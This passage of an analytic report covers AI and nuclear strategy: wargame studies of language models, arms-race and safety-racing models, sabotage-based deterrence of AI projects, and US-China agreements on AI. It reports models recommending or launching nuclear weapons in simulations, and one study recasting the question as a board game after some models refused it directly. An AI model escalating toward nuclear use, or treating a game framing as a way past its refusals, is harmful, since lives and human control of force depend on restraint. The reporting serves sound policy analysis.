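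Without any instruction about how to reason, Claude's launch rate in English was 40 per cent. Telling it to write out its analysis in English more than doubled that rate. So asking a model to think harder does not in itself reduce escalation, although it did for Elbaum and Panter when the request was about reducing risk.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results show the influence of scenario design. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of answers to Jensen and colleagues, reached nuclear use in 64 per cent of Payne's games, and launched in 93 to 100 per cent of Touchent's runs. Some of the gap exists because a game contains many decisions. A 2 per cent chance on each of 15 turns gives a chance of about 26 per cent over a whole game. Most of the rest probably comes from the rules, since Payne rewarded the side that escalated further, and in Touchent's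 runs a launch was decisive and carried no penalty.

### What a military buyer could conclude

Nobody dies in these games, and a model may treat them as puzzles to win. Touchent chose the board-game setting because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about launching nuclear weapons. A model that launches in a game may therefore refuse when asked directly. That is only partly reassuring, because a staff officer preparing a wargame would also present the question as a game.

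Newer models have also replaced the ones in Payne's games, as he expected. They may be calmer or more aggressive, and only new tests can show which.

The models in Payne's games acted as commanders, but a model in real use is much more likely to draft options for a person. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear use. The danger then depends largely on whether the person follows the model's bad advice, and none of the three 2026 studies put a person in that position. An experienced officer might reject a rash recommendation at once, or might accept it, as students often accepted a faulty computer aid's advice in the automation-bias experiments. Jensen and colleagues also worry that software that suggests nuclear threats so readily could make them seem normal.

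A model's restraint in one test is weak evidence that it will show restraint in another. The simulations do not establish that language models would start a nuclear war, or that a particular developer's models are safe. A sensible buyer would therefore test the complete system before fielding it, with the prompts, documents and languages that staff will use.

Five runs of each question are too few. If a model recommends nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, five runs have less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. A tester needs about 150 runs for a 95 per cent chance. The tests should include deadlines, because these coincided with a large change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. They should also let the model propose concessions in its own words. Experienced officers should answer the same questions, because none of the three 2026 studies compared its models with people.

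Until a system has passed such tests, it is safest to use it for generating ideas and rehearsing crises, with staff seeing many answers to each question. Relying on a model to predict a real rival is much harder to justify. Payne's models often predicted their opponents well, but they made some of their worst mistakes just before a deadline, when they predicted restraint from an opponent that was about to use nuclear weapons.

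## Arms-race spirals and the fear of falling behind

Thorough testing takes months, and a government that expects its rival to skip the tests may decide that it doesn't have time for them either. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called the underlying problem the security dilemma. No higher authority protects states, so each arms for its own safety. Its neighbours cannot be sure that it only wants safety, so they arm too, and all of them may end up less secure even though none wanted a war.

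Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that a less secure rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes if the rival responds by building up until the old balance returns at a higher cost, or by turning to weapons that make war more likely.

### Firmness, concession and the same evidence

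In the 1970s Robert Jervis contrasted two models of a hostile-looking rival. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid. Threats and new weapons confirm its fears, so it arms further, and the remedy is reassurance. The usual example is 1914, when each power's mobilisation alarmed the others. In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and looking for weakness, so concessions encourage it to demand more and the remedy is firmness. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He broke up the rest within six months.

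The two models imply opposite policies, but almost any behaviour fits both. If the rival responds to firmness by building up its forces, one adviser concludes that it is afraid, and another that it is ambitious and needed a firmer response. If the rival backs down, the first concludes that it was never dangerous, and the second that firmness worked. Leaders also know that their own intentions are peaceful and tend to assume that the rival knows this too, so they interpret its build-up as aggression.

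A government learns little about a rival's motives from whether the rival matches its build-up. In an invented example, the government thinks its rival is equally likely to be fearful or aggressive, and expects a fearful rival to match a new weapon 80 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 90 per cent. If the rival does match it, the chance that the rival is aggressive rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. A limited concession is more informative. If a fearful rival would return the gesture 60 per cent of the time and an aggressive one 10 per cent, a returned gesture lowers the chance that the rival is aggressive to 14 per cent, and a refusal raises it to 69 per cent. The concession has to be small enough that the government can survive a wrong guess.

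Probasco and colleagues found Chinese requests aimed at countering perceived American advantages, and these requests are similarly ambiguous. A frightened China would make them, but so would one planning to seize Taiwan.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was mildest where states could tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Sarah Kreps's paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) explains why AI makes it worse. Outsiders can count missiles, but they cannot easily inspect the data sets, private code and computing clusters that progress in AI depends on.

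### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, expressed the spiral in two equations:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of armament, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The term *ky* is the first state's reaction to its rival's arms, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term −*ax* is the drag from the cost of its own arms, which Richardson called fatigue. The constant *g* is grievance or ambition, which would lead the state to arm even if its rival had no arms. A negative *g* represents goodwill. In the second equation, *l*, *b* and *h* are the other state's values of *k*, *a* and *g*.

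The table starts both states from zero, with *a* and *b* at 0.2 and *g* and *h* at 1.

| Reaction rate of both states | After 5 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 8.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 63.9 | 1,474 | No limit |

When the two states are alike and *k* is smaller than *a*, each state's arms level settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*). When they differ, the levels settle if *ab* is greater than *kl*. For two like states with *a* at 0.2, raising the reaction rate *k* from 0.1 to 0.15 doubles the final level, and raising it past 0.2 removes the limit. After five years, though, arms levels look similar whether or not the rivalry will eventually settle.

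If both states halve their grievances, a stable rivalry settles at half the level, but a runaway one is only delayed by about seven years. Restraint by one state can be enough to stop a runaway race. If the first state reacts to the other's arms at a rate of 0.3 and the second at only 0.1, the first settles at 50 and the second at 30. This leaves the more cautious state permanently inferior, a result few defence ministers would defend to a parliament.

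Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. They leave out planning, bargaining and war, set no limit on budgets, and count a good weapon the same as a bad one. With positive reaction rates, they also exclude Jervis's deterrence model, in which a rival that sees strength gives up, because that would require *l*, the rival's reaction rate, to be negative. Applying the equations to AI is harder still because nobody has a unit for measuring *x*, the level of arms.

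The equations also assume that each state knows how heavily armed the other is. If both overestimate by 50 percent, a reaction rate of 0.15 acts like one of 0.225, and arms levels that would have settled at 20 grow without limit.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

At a Soviet air show in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 new Bison bombers, but the Soviet air force had apparently flown some of them past twice. American intelligence then forecast several hundred Soviet long-range bombers by the end of the decade, and in 1956 Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The Soviet Union built fewer than 200. American U-2 spy planes began to find the supposed bomber bases nearly empty in the summer of 1956, but the flights were secret, so Eisenhower could not use the photographs to answer his critics.

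Americans then began to fear falling behind in missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts thought the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably four.

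The United States nonetheless went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false estimate was only one cause, along with inter-service rivalry and the wish for a secure second strike. Still, Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the build-up, said in 1967 that with better information the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. Khrushchev had meant his bluff as a deterrent, but it helped produce an American force that his successors spent a decade trying to match.

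States also underestimate their rivals. Wohlstetter showed in 1974 that American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s had mostly been too low. Similarly, senior American officials said they had not expected the AI model R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

Satellite photographs settled the missile gap because launchers are large and fixed in place, but no photograph could settle an argument about an AI gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that tests of AI's capabilities are often very inaccurate. It also quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that "US-associated actors" created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Some of those actors are technology companies that would gain from a race, as the Air Force gained from the bomber gap.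 Their interest in a race is a reason to check their figures, but it doesn't prove the figures wrong.

### Is military AI an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that military AI competition was not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more comparable rivals to raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and possibly as high as 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China were close rivals, but AI was a small part of military spending. Bloomberg estimated American military AI research at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre also considered AI a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and thought "security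 dilemma" was a better name for the competition.

Budgets have grown since then. The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2026 listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion, or about 1.3 per cent of a total of roughly $1.01 trillion. The $13.4 billion covers whole drones as well as software, so it is not directly comparable with Bloomberg's figure. The total was about 13 per cent higher than the year before, or perhaps 10 per cent after inflation, and most of the increase came from a one-off spending bill. China announced increases of 7.2 per cent for 2025 and 7 per cent for 2026. On these figures, US spending growth reached Wallace's threshold for a single year, while China's was faster than normal but stayed below it.

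For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration sought about $1.5 trillion, including more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare. An increase of that size would put American growth far above the threshold. Wallace's definition would still apply only if Chinese growth also accelerated and the rivalry, rather than domestic politics, explained both. Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds under that definition, but by a much smaller margin than in 2021.

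Wallace's test may also work poorly for AI, because private companies pay for most of the research and handing a decision to software costs far less than building a battleship. Budgets would hardly show the "arms race in speed" that Scharre himself allows could happen. He uses the phrase as biologists do, for predators and prey that evolve faster and faster with no lasting gain to either.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it likely that smaller conflicts accelerate military AI competition by showing what works and spreading that knowledge. In Richardson's model, a successful drone attack in Ukraine may raise *k*, the strength of a country's response to its rival's arms, even in countries that have no part in the fighting. They say that whether this makes a great-power war more likely depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack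 or defence.

### Cutting safety to win

A race can do harm even if nobody spends too much, because competitors may cut testing to save time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

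Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The follower could instead win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, and would then expect about *s* − *d*. This is better for the follower whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so *d*/*e* is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it.

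With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead, the chance rises to 80 per cent if each team regards the other's victory as no better than a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity of 1. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. A smaller lead increases the danger just as greater enmity does. At an enmity of 0.4, a lead of 0.05 leaves an 87.5 per cent chance of disaster.

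Armstrong and his co-authors also found that, in their model, danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know it is narrowly behind has less reason to take risks.

The result depends on safety work putting a team at a disadvantage. But an army that wants a drone to hit the right vehicle needs much of the same testing that makes the drone safe, and a force that skips it may field a drone that does not work. The model also fails if second place is nearly as good as first, perhaps because the loser can copy the winner within months. It is weaker if the contest is repeated, since a team that cuts corners today can expect others to do so tomorrow, or if some authority can inspect both teams. However, the model also assumes that everyone knows the true risk and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The outcome would be worse if teams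 were overconfident or the losing side had an unsafe weapon of its own.

Evidence that competition erodes safety is stronger for companies than for armed forces. Miles Brundage, in the collection with Kreps and colleagues, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their policies that they may relax safeguards if competitors do. Companies used to hold models back for many months in some cases, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers days or weeks. Brundage grants that better procedures explain some of the change.

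Military examples tend to involve pressures other than a race. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 people. Scharre quotes the programme's manager, who said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. No rival was about to field a better tiltrotor aircraft. Programmes evidently cut corners without a race, and a race would add to the existing pressures. The Pentagon's decision to treat slowness as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" fits the model's prediction for a government that sees a narrow lead and a hated rival.

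### Fear of a decisive lead

Enmity would be highest in a race whose winner could dominate everyone else. Some analysts expect superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to give its first developer that power. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level general AI first.

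Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such a project would provoke rivals to attack it. Satellites would spot its data centre, and Chinese nationals would make up a large share of the researchers it needed. They think rivals already deter each other through "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM).

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. A state that built it and lost control would also endanger them.
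2. The most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year.
3. Rivals will understand this and won't wait for the project to finish.
4. They can stop it. Spies can learn what to target, and insiders or hackers can quietly spoil a training run. If that fails, a state can attack the cooling or power supply through computer networks, or bomb the data centre.
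5. Each state knows this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states threaten to wreck a rival's AI project before it succeeds. MAIM is therefore mainly deterrence by denial, and carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack. To keep the standoff from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of sabotage means, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. They also want states to agree not to fortify the data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

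James Fearon, in his paper for Kreps and colleagues, disputes the premise that AI could let one state dominate others. He argues that no AI could make a disarming strike or a perfect missile defence reliable enough to risk a country on. The attacker could not rehearse either one, a problem that Reagan's missile shield also faced, and the defender could disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with superintelligence, in his view, could not safely invade North Korea. If he is right, falling behind is bearable and preventive attack is foolish. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, and a leader who expects to lose the country's deterrent may attack even if that fear is groundless.

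#### Could rivals see it coming?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would watch the wrong things. They can see chips, computing power and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested. They would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, some at several sites. The United States might miss a real Chinese superintelligence project, or it might mistake a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service for such a project and attack the stockpile.

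Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. They are right on the first point, but they leave out that the threat of sabotage gives projects more reason to hide and to spread false reports that they are behind. Inspections would have to overcome that incentive.

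#### Where is the red line?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list unclear red lines as one way AI differs from nuclear weapons. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that recursive self-improvement by AI might take only days or weeks, so a rival that waited for it to begin would be too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that fully autonomous AI research is itself a usable line. Deterrence also doesn't need a precise line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a blackout happens at a definite moment, whereas AI takes over research gradually, so a government that objects at 90 per cent automation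 must explain why it tolerated 80 per cent. Rendall and colleagues think that coding agents may already mark the early stages of this process.

#### Would sabotage work?

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that threatening to destroy a state's project gives the state little reason to stop, because stopping also means losing the project. This objection weakens as sabotage becomes more reliable. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state, the project costs 100 and stopping costs nothing. The state should then continue unless sabotage would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Ordinary hacking is unlikely to be that reliable against a laboratory that keeps backups.

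Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Sabotage and guarding against it would slow the project, and a state that fortified its data centres and refused all talks would reveal its aims. They also stress that projects are vulnerable now, because most laboratories have lax security and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one. These points are better evidence that MAIM would delay a rival than that it would prevent one from succeeding, and the authors do present the standoff as a way to gain some years for better agreements. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that laboratories protect their models from terrorists and other rogue actors, and much of that protection would hinder foreign saboteurs too.

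#### Would it stay limited?

Rehman and his co-authors also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence, and they expect norms to shift as governments grasp the danger. The saboteur may see it as self-defence, but the target would probably disagree about who had started the fight, and both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either side going to war over an activity that looks harmless, though they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

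Deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable also runs against Schelling's rule that each side gains when the other's forces are well protected. Mueller lists hardening, concealment and spare capacity among the ways to discourage a preventive attack, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* treats hardening as a provocation. The latter view has some merit, because destroying a rival's data centre would not remove the rival's hackers or missiles, so neither side could protect its own project by striking first. But this holds only until the projects produce weapons. Once AI is running a country's cyber defences, the data centre becomes a military target like any other.

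Mueller notes that China might not want to attack, because sabotage could destroy something it hoped to have. It could instead let American companies make the advances first, steal or copy the results, and put them to use faster.

### Speed or caution

*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) makes the bluntest recent case for competing. It argues that AI weapons depend on chips, software and drone designs that many countries already have and can easily hide, so inspectors could not verify a treaty, and their visits would give them a chance to spy. Ferguson thinks the United States failed in its war against Iran because it relied on expensive crewed weapons. A Pentagon plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expects to make ten million in 2026. Ferguson discloses financial interests in the subject, including stakes in six AI venture funds and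 in Nvidia. His production figures are still a serious argument, but his claim that a modernised force would have won in Iran is speculation.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, compares the speed of AI research with that of military procurement. At the pace of progress between 1994 and 2016, scientists would not have predicted protein structures as accurately as AlphaFold, an AI system, does until the 2070s. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, by contrast, began in 2020. It is due in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI finds a way to defeat it, the Navy cannot redesign it in time. The paper suggests preparing many different means of retaliation, but concedes that this could invite a destabilising arms race.

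Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. The formula *d*/*e* supports his argument, since a larger *d* allows more safety, but it doesn't show how to get the lead. If China speeds up in response to an American push for a lead, *d* may stay the same while *e* rises. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan depends on China refraining from preventive war and on Washington using its lead for safety when the time comes. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

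Their own paper, from October 2026, is the fullest case against racing. They argue that the United States might lose the race, and that whoever wins might lose control of the result. A race could also start a war by automating more decisions, making the balance of power harder to read, and raising the stakes over Taiwan, where much of the world's supply of advanced chips is made. They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, because neither its public statements nor its behaviour suggests it, and there is less secrecy than there was around nuclear weapons. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

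The evidence about China is the weak point. China's public silence fits both of Jervis's models, because a government with a secret programme would also say little. The argument from error is stronger. If China is not racing, an American sprint could make it start. If China is already racing, a sprint still increases the chance that one side releases something it cannot control.

In Kreps and colleagues, Kreps and Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to full general AI is the dangerous one, so states should get through it quickly and openly. Brundage thinks hurrying itself causes accidents. Much of their disagreement is about timing. Kreps assumes that full general AI is 15 to 30 years away, so moving quickly would shorten decades of suspicion. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically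 valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, so hurrying would save little time and a lot could go wrong. Kreps's proposal also relies on openness, which rivals in a race have reason to avoid and which, in the safety model, can make a close race more dangerous.

Ferguson wants more drones and better targeting, while Rendall and colleagues chiefly fear the automation of AI research. A government could in principle buy a million drones and still refuse to let AI systems design their own successors. Its rival would struggle to confirm that refusal, because work on drones and targeting uses the same chips and many of the same engineers as work on automating AI research.

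## Agreements between rivals on human control, incidents and limits

Rival governments that cannot inspect each other's software can still agree on how their forces will behave when they meet and whom to call if something goes wrong. These agreements are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce the risk of misreading a rival. Arms control goes further, because states promise not to develop, field or use certain weapons. Horowitz and Scharre's paper for CNAS divides confidence-building measures into four kinds: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting how ready forces are or where they operate.

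In the first-strike calculation, a confidence-building measure mainly lowers *a*, a state's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. Arms control can also change *F* and *S*, the losses from striking first and from being struck, because it changes the forces themselves. Confidence-building measures are easier to accept because nobody gives up a weapon, but they do little for a state whose missiles really are vulnerable.

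### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum creating a direct line between their leaders. The original hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave translators time and kept leaders from having to answer immediately. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier, and operators sent test messages around the clock.

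Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow that the carrier aircraft heading for the scene were going only to help the ship. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean might have seen the aircraft without knowing what orders the pilots had. The hotline let Johnson explain the purpose of the flights, though he could just as easily have used it to lie.

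The Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with the behaviour of ships and aircraft directly. American and Soviet warships had spent the 1960s shadowing and harassing each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with two Soviet warships on successive days. The two governments signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Its main rules were simple:

- Ships had to stay well clear of the other side's ships and avoid manoeuvring through its formations.
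- Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge.
- Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects near them.
- Ships had to signal when they were exercising with submarines nearby.
- Each side had to give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft.

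The agreement did not limit how many ships either side built or where they sailed on the high seas, and it set no minimum distance between ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review the past year's incidents, and naval attachés handled complaints between meetings.

American officials said in the 1980s that serious incidents had become much rarer than in the late 1960s, but neither navy published a consistent count. CNAS refers only to the agreement's "perceived success". The improvement also coincided with a general easing of tension in the early 1970s, so the rules may not fully explain it. Rules meant to prevent accidents could also do little about deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

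Navies had good reasons to comply the rest of the time. Both had large fleets at sea, so a captain who harassed the other side could expect the same treatment, and a collision would endanger his own crew. The other ship could photograph any breach. The officers who reviewed breaches were professionals meeting in private, with less need than politicians to posture. Compliance also deprived neither navy of anything it needed for a war.

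These conditions do not hold everywhere. The United States and China signed agreements on maritime safety in 1998 and on air and sea encounters in 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued. China wants American surveillance off its coast to stop, so rules that make the surveillance safer do not resolve its objection. Some Chinese analysts have compared such rules to a seat belt that encourages the driver to speed.

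Even an agreement that fails to prevent a clash may limit the damage. China and India fought along their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements covering it. But both sides generally avoided firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required. Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths.

### Rules of the road for machines

The same paper lists possible measures for military AI, which Horowitz and Scharre offer as ideas to examine, not as recommendations. The table gives the main ones.

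| Measure | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between armed forces | Officers ask privately how an uncrewed vehicle will behave in a disputed area | Hardest to arrange when trust is lowest |
| Code of conduct | States agree on written principles for adopting AI | A state that complies may suffer if others cheat |
| Openness about testing | States publish their test procedures, without technical details | A rival may learn to build better weapons |
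| Joint civilian research | Scientists work together on AI safety | The findings may also have military uses |
| Markings | Paint, lights or radio signals show how autonomous a vehicle is | Others may disbelieve or misunderstand the signal |
| Off-limits areas | States keep autonomous systems out of agreed zones | A state may fear weakening its claim to the area |
| Human control of nuclear launch | States rule out automatic launch | A state that fears losing its leaders may want an automatic system |
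| Crews on nuclear aircraft and submarines | States keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed ones | One-way weapons such as Poseidon may fall outside the rule |

If sharing test methods helps a rival test its systems properly, the rival will have fewer accidents, but its weapons will also work better in a war. Danzig's argument that the United States should help its opponents control their technology faces the same problem. Sharing looks most worthwhile for systems whose failure could start a war, such as missile warning, and least worthwhile for something like artillery software, where a rival's error would mostly hurt the rival.

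The most developed idea is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces, require notice before a state sent them into disputed areas, and give officers a way to resolve questions, perhaps including a hotline. CNAS also draws on the older law of prizes, which governed how warships and privateers could treat the ships they met. The captains of warships and privateers spent months out of contact with their governments, much like an autonomous drone without a radio link, so other captains needed to know what to expect from them.

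This approach avoids part of the verification problem because outsiders nearby can see whether a navy's patrol drone keeps its distance, even though they cannot read its code.

States could agree that their autonomous systems will fire only if fired upon. If every state followed this rule, no autonomous system would fire first except by error. But the rule would not stop the patrol drone and the ship in the earlier example from approaching and tracking each other until they are dangerously close. An agreement would therefore also need rules about approach and radar tracking. It would need to limit how systems respond to an apparent attack too, because a drone that misclassified a collision as an attack could fire back without breaking the rule as written.

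Some of the reasons navies complied would be weaker with machines. A captain who cut across another ship's bow put his own sailors at risk, but a government that sends a drone would lose only the drone. It could also blame a deliberate breach on a software fault. On the other hand, drones would remove the risk of a captain acting out of anger or showing off, and a safe-distance rule in their software would apply at all times, not only during inspections. But a single update can change a drone's behaviour, so an annual review would be too slow. Governments would have to notify each other whenever an update changed how a system behaved near foreign forces.

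Such rules seem more likely to last in peacetime than in war. Before the First World War, prize law in effect required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which left the submarine vulnerable. The temptation to ignore the rule was too strong, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. If a rule required drones to hold fire whenever they lost contact with an operator, militaries would be similarly tempted to ignore it as soon as an enemy began jamming.

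### Declarations that the largest powers did not all join

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators, test systems throughout their service, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

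The February version also said that states should keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version, which more governments could accept, left out this commitment, the one that mattered most for nuclear war.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost the support of both the United States and China. Both countries supported a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final text. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

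The A Coruña text calls for human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Ukraine's signature suggests that these principles do not prevent a country from using AI drones in a war for survival. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described other countries' reluctance as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them while their adversaries do not.

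Declarations can still influence the governments that sign them. CNAS points out that officials who want more careful testing can cite a public commitment in arguments with colleagues. In Washington, though, those officials must now also answer Hegseth's January memo, in which he ranks delay as the greater danger. A promise that visibly conflicts with a state's actions can also damage the state's credibility and the norm the promise was meant to support.

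### What Washington and Beijing have said

Presidents Biden and Xi made the first joint US-Chinese statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. It affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement did not define human control or set up inspections.

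In September 2026, before Xi's state visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue that would include notifying each other of AI-related national security incidents. The White House and China's State Council then published separate accounts of what the presidents had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table compares these accounts with those of the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November.

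| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue agreed in September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", next exchange *by* November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange *in* November |
| Channel agreed in September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, in November | People involved in any military decision; no autonomy for "major military actions" | AI always under human control |

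The difference in names is probably harmless. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference could still cause trouble if an official had to decide whether a fault in an ordinary targeting program counted as an "SI incident".

The difference over human control matters more. The American version in the table comes from Bessent's CNBC interview, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes. The Chinese version comes from the Xinhua news agency, as relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's wording concerns AI safety in general and does not single out military decisions. If Bessent is right, the presidents went well beyond the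 nuclear statement of 2024. But his recollection in an interview is weak evidence of a commitment that the Chinese government has not repeated.

It is also unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that officials had already held AI talks alongside trade consultations in September. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release. The accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe a conversation between the presidents, not a session of the dialogue.

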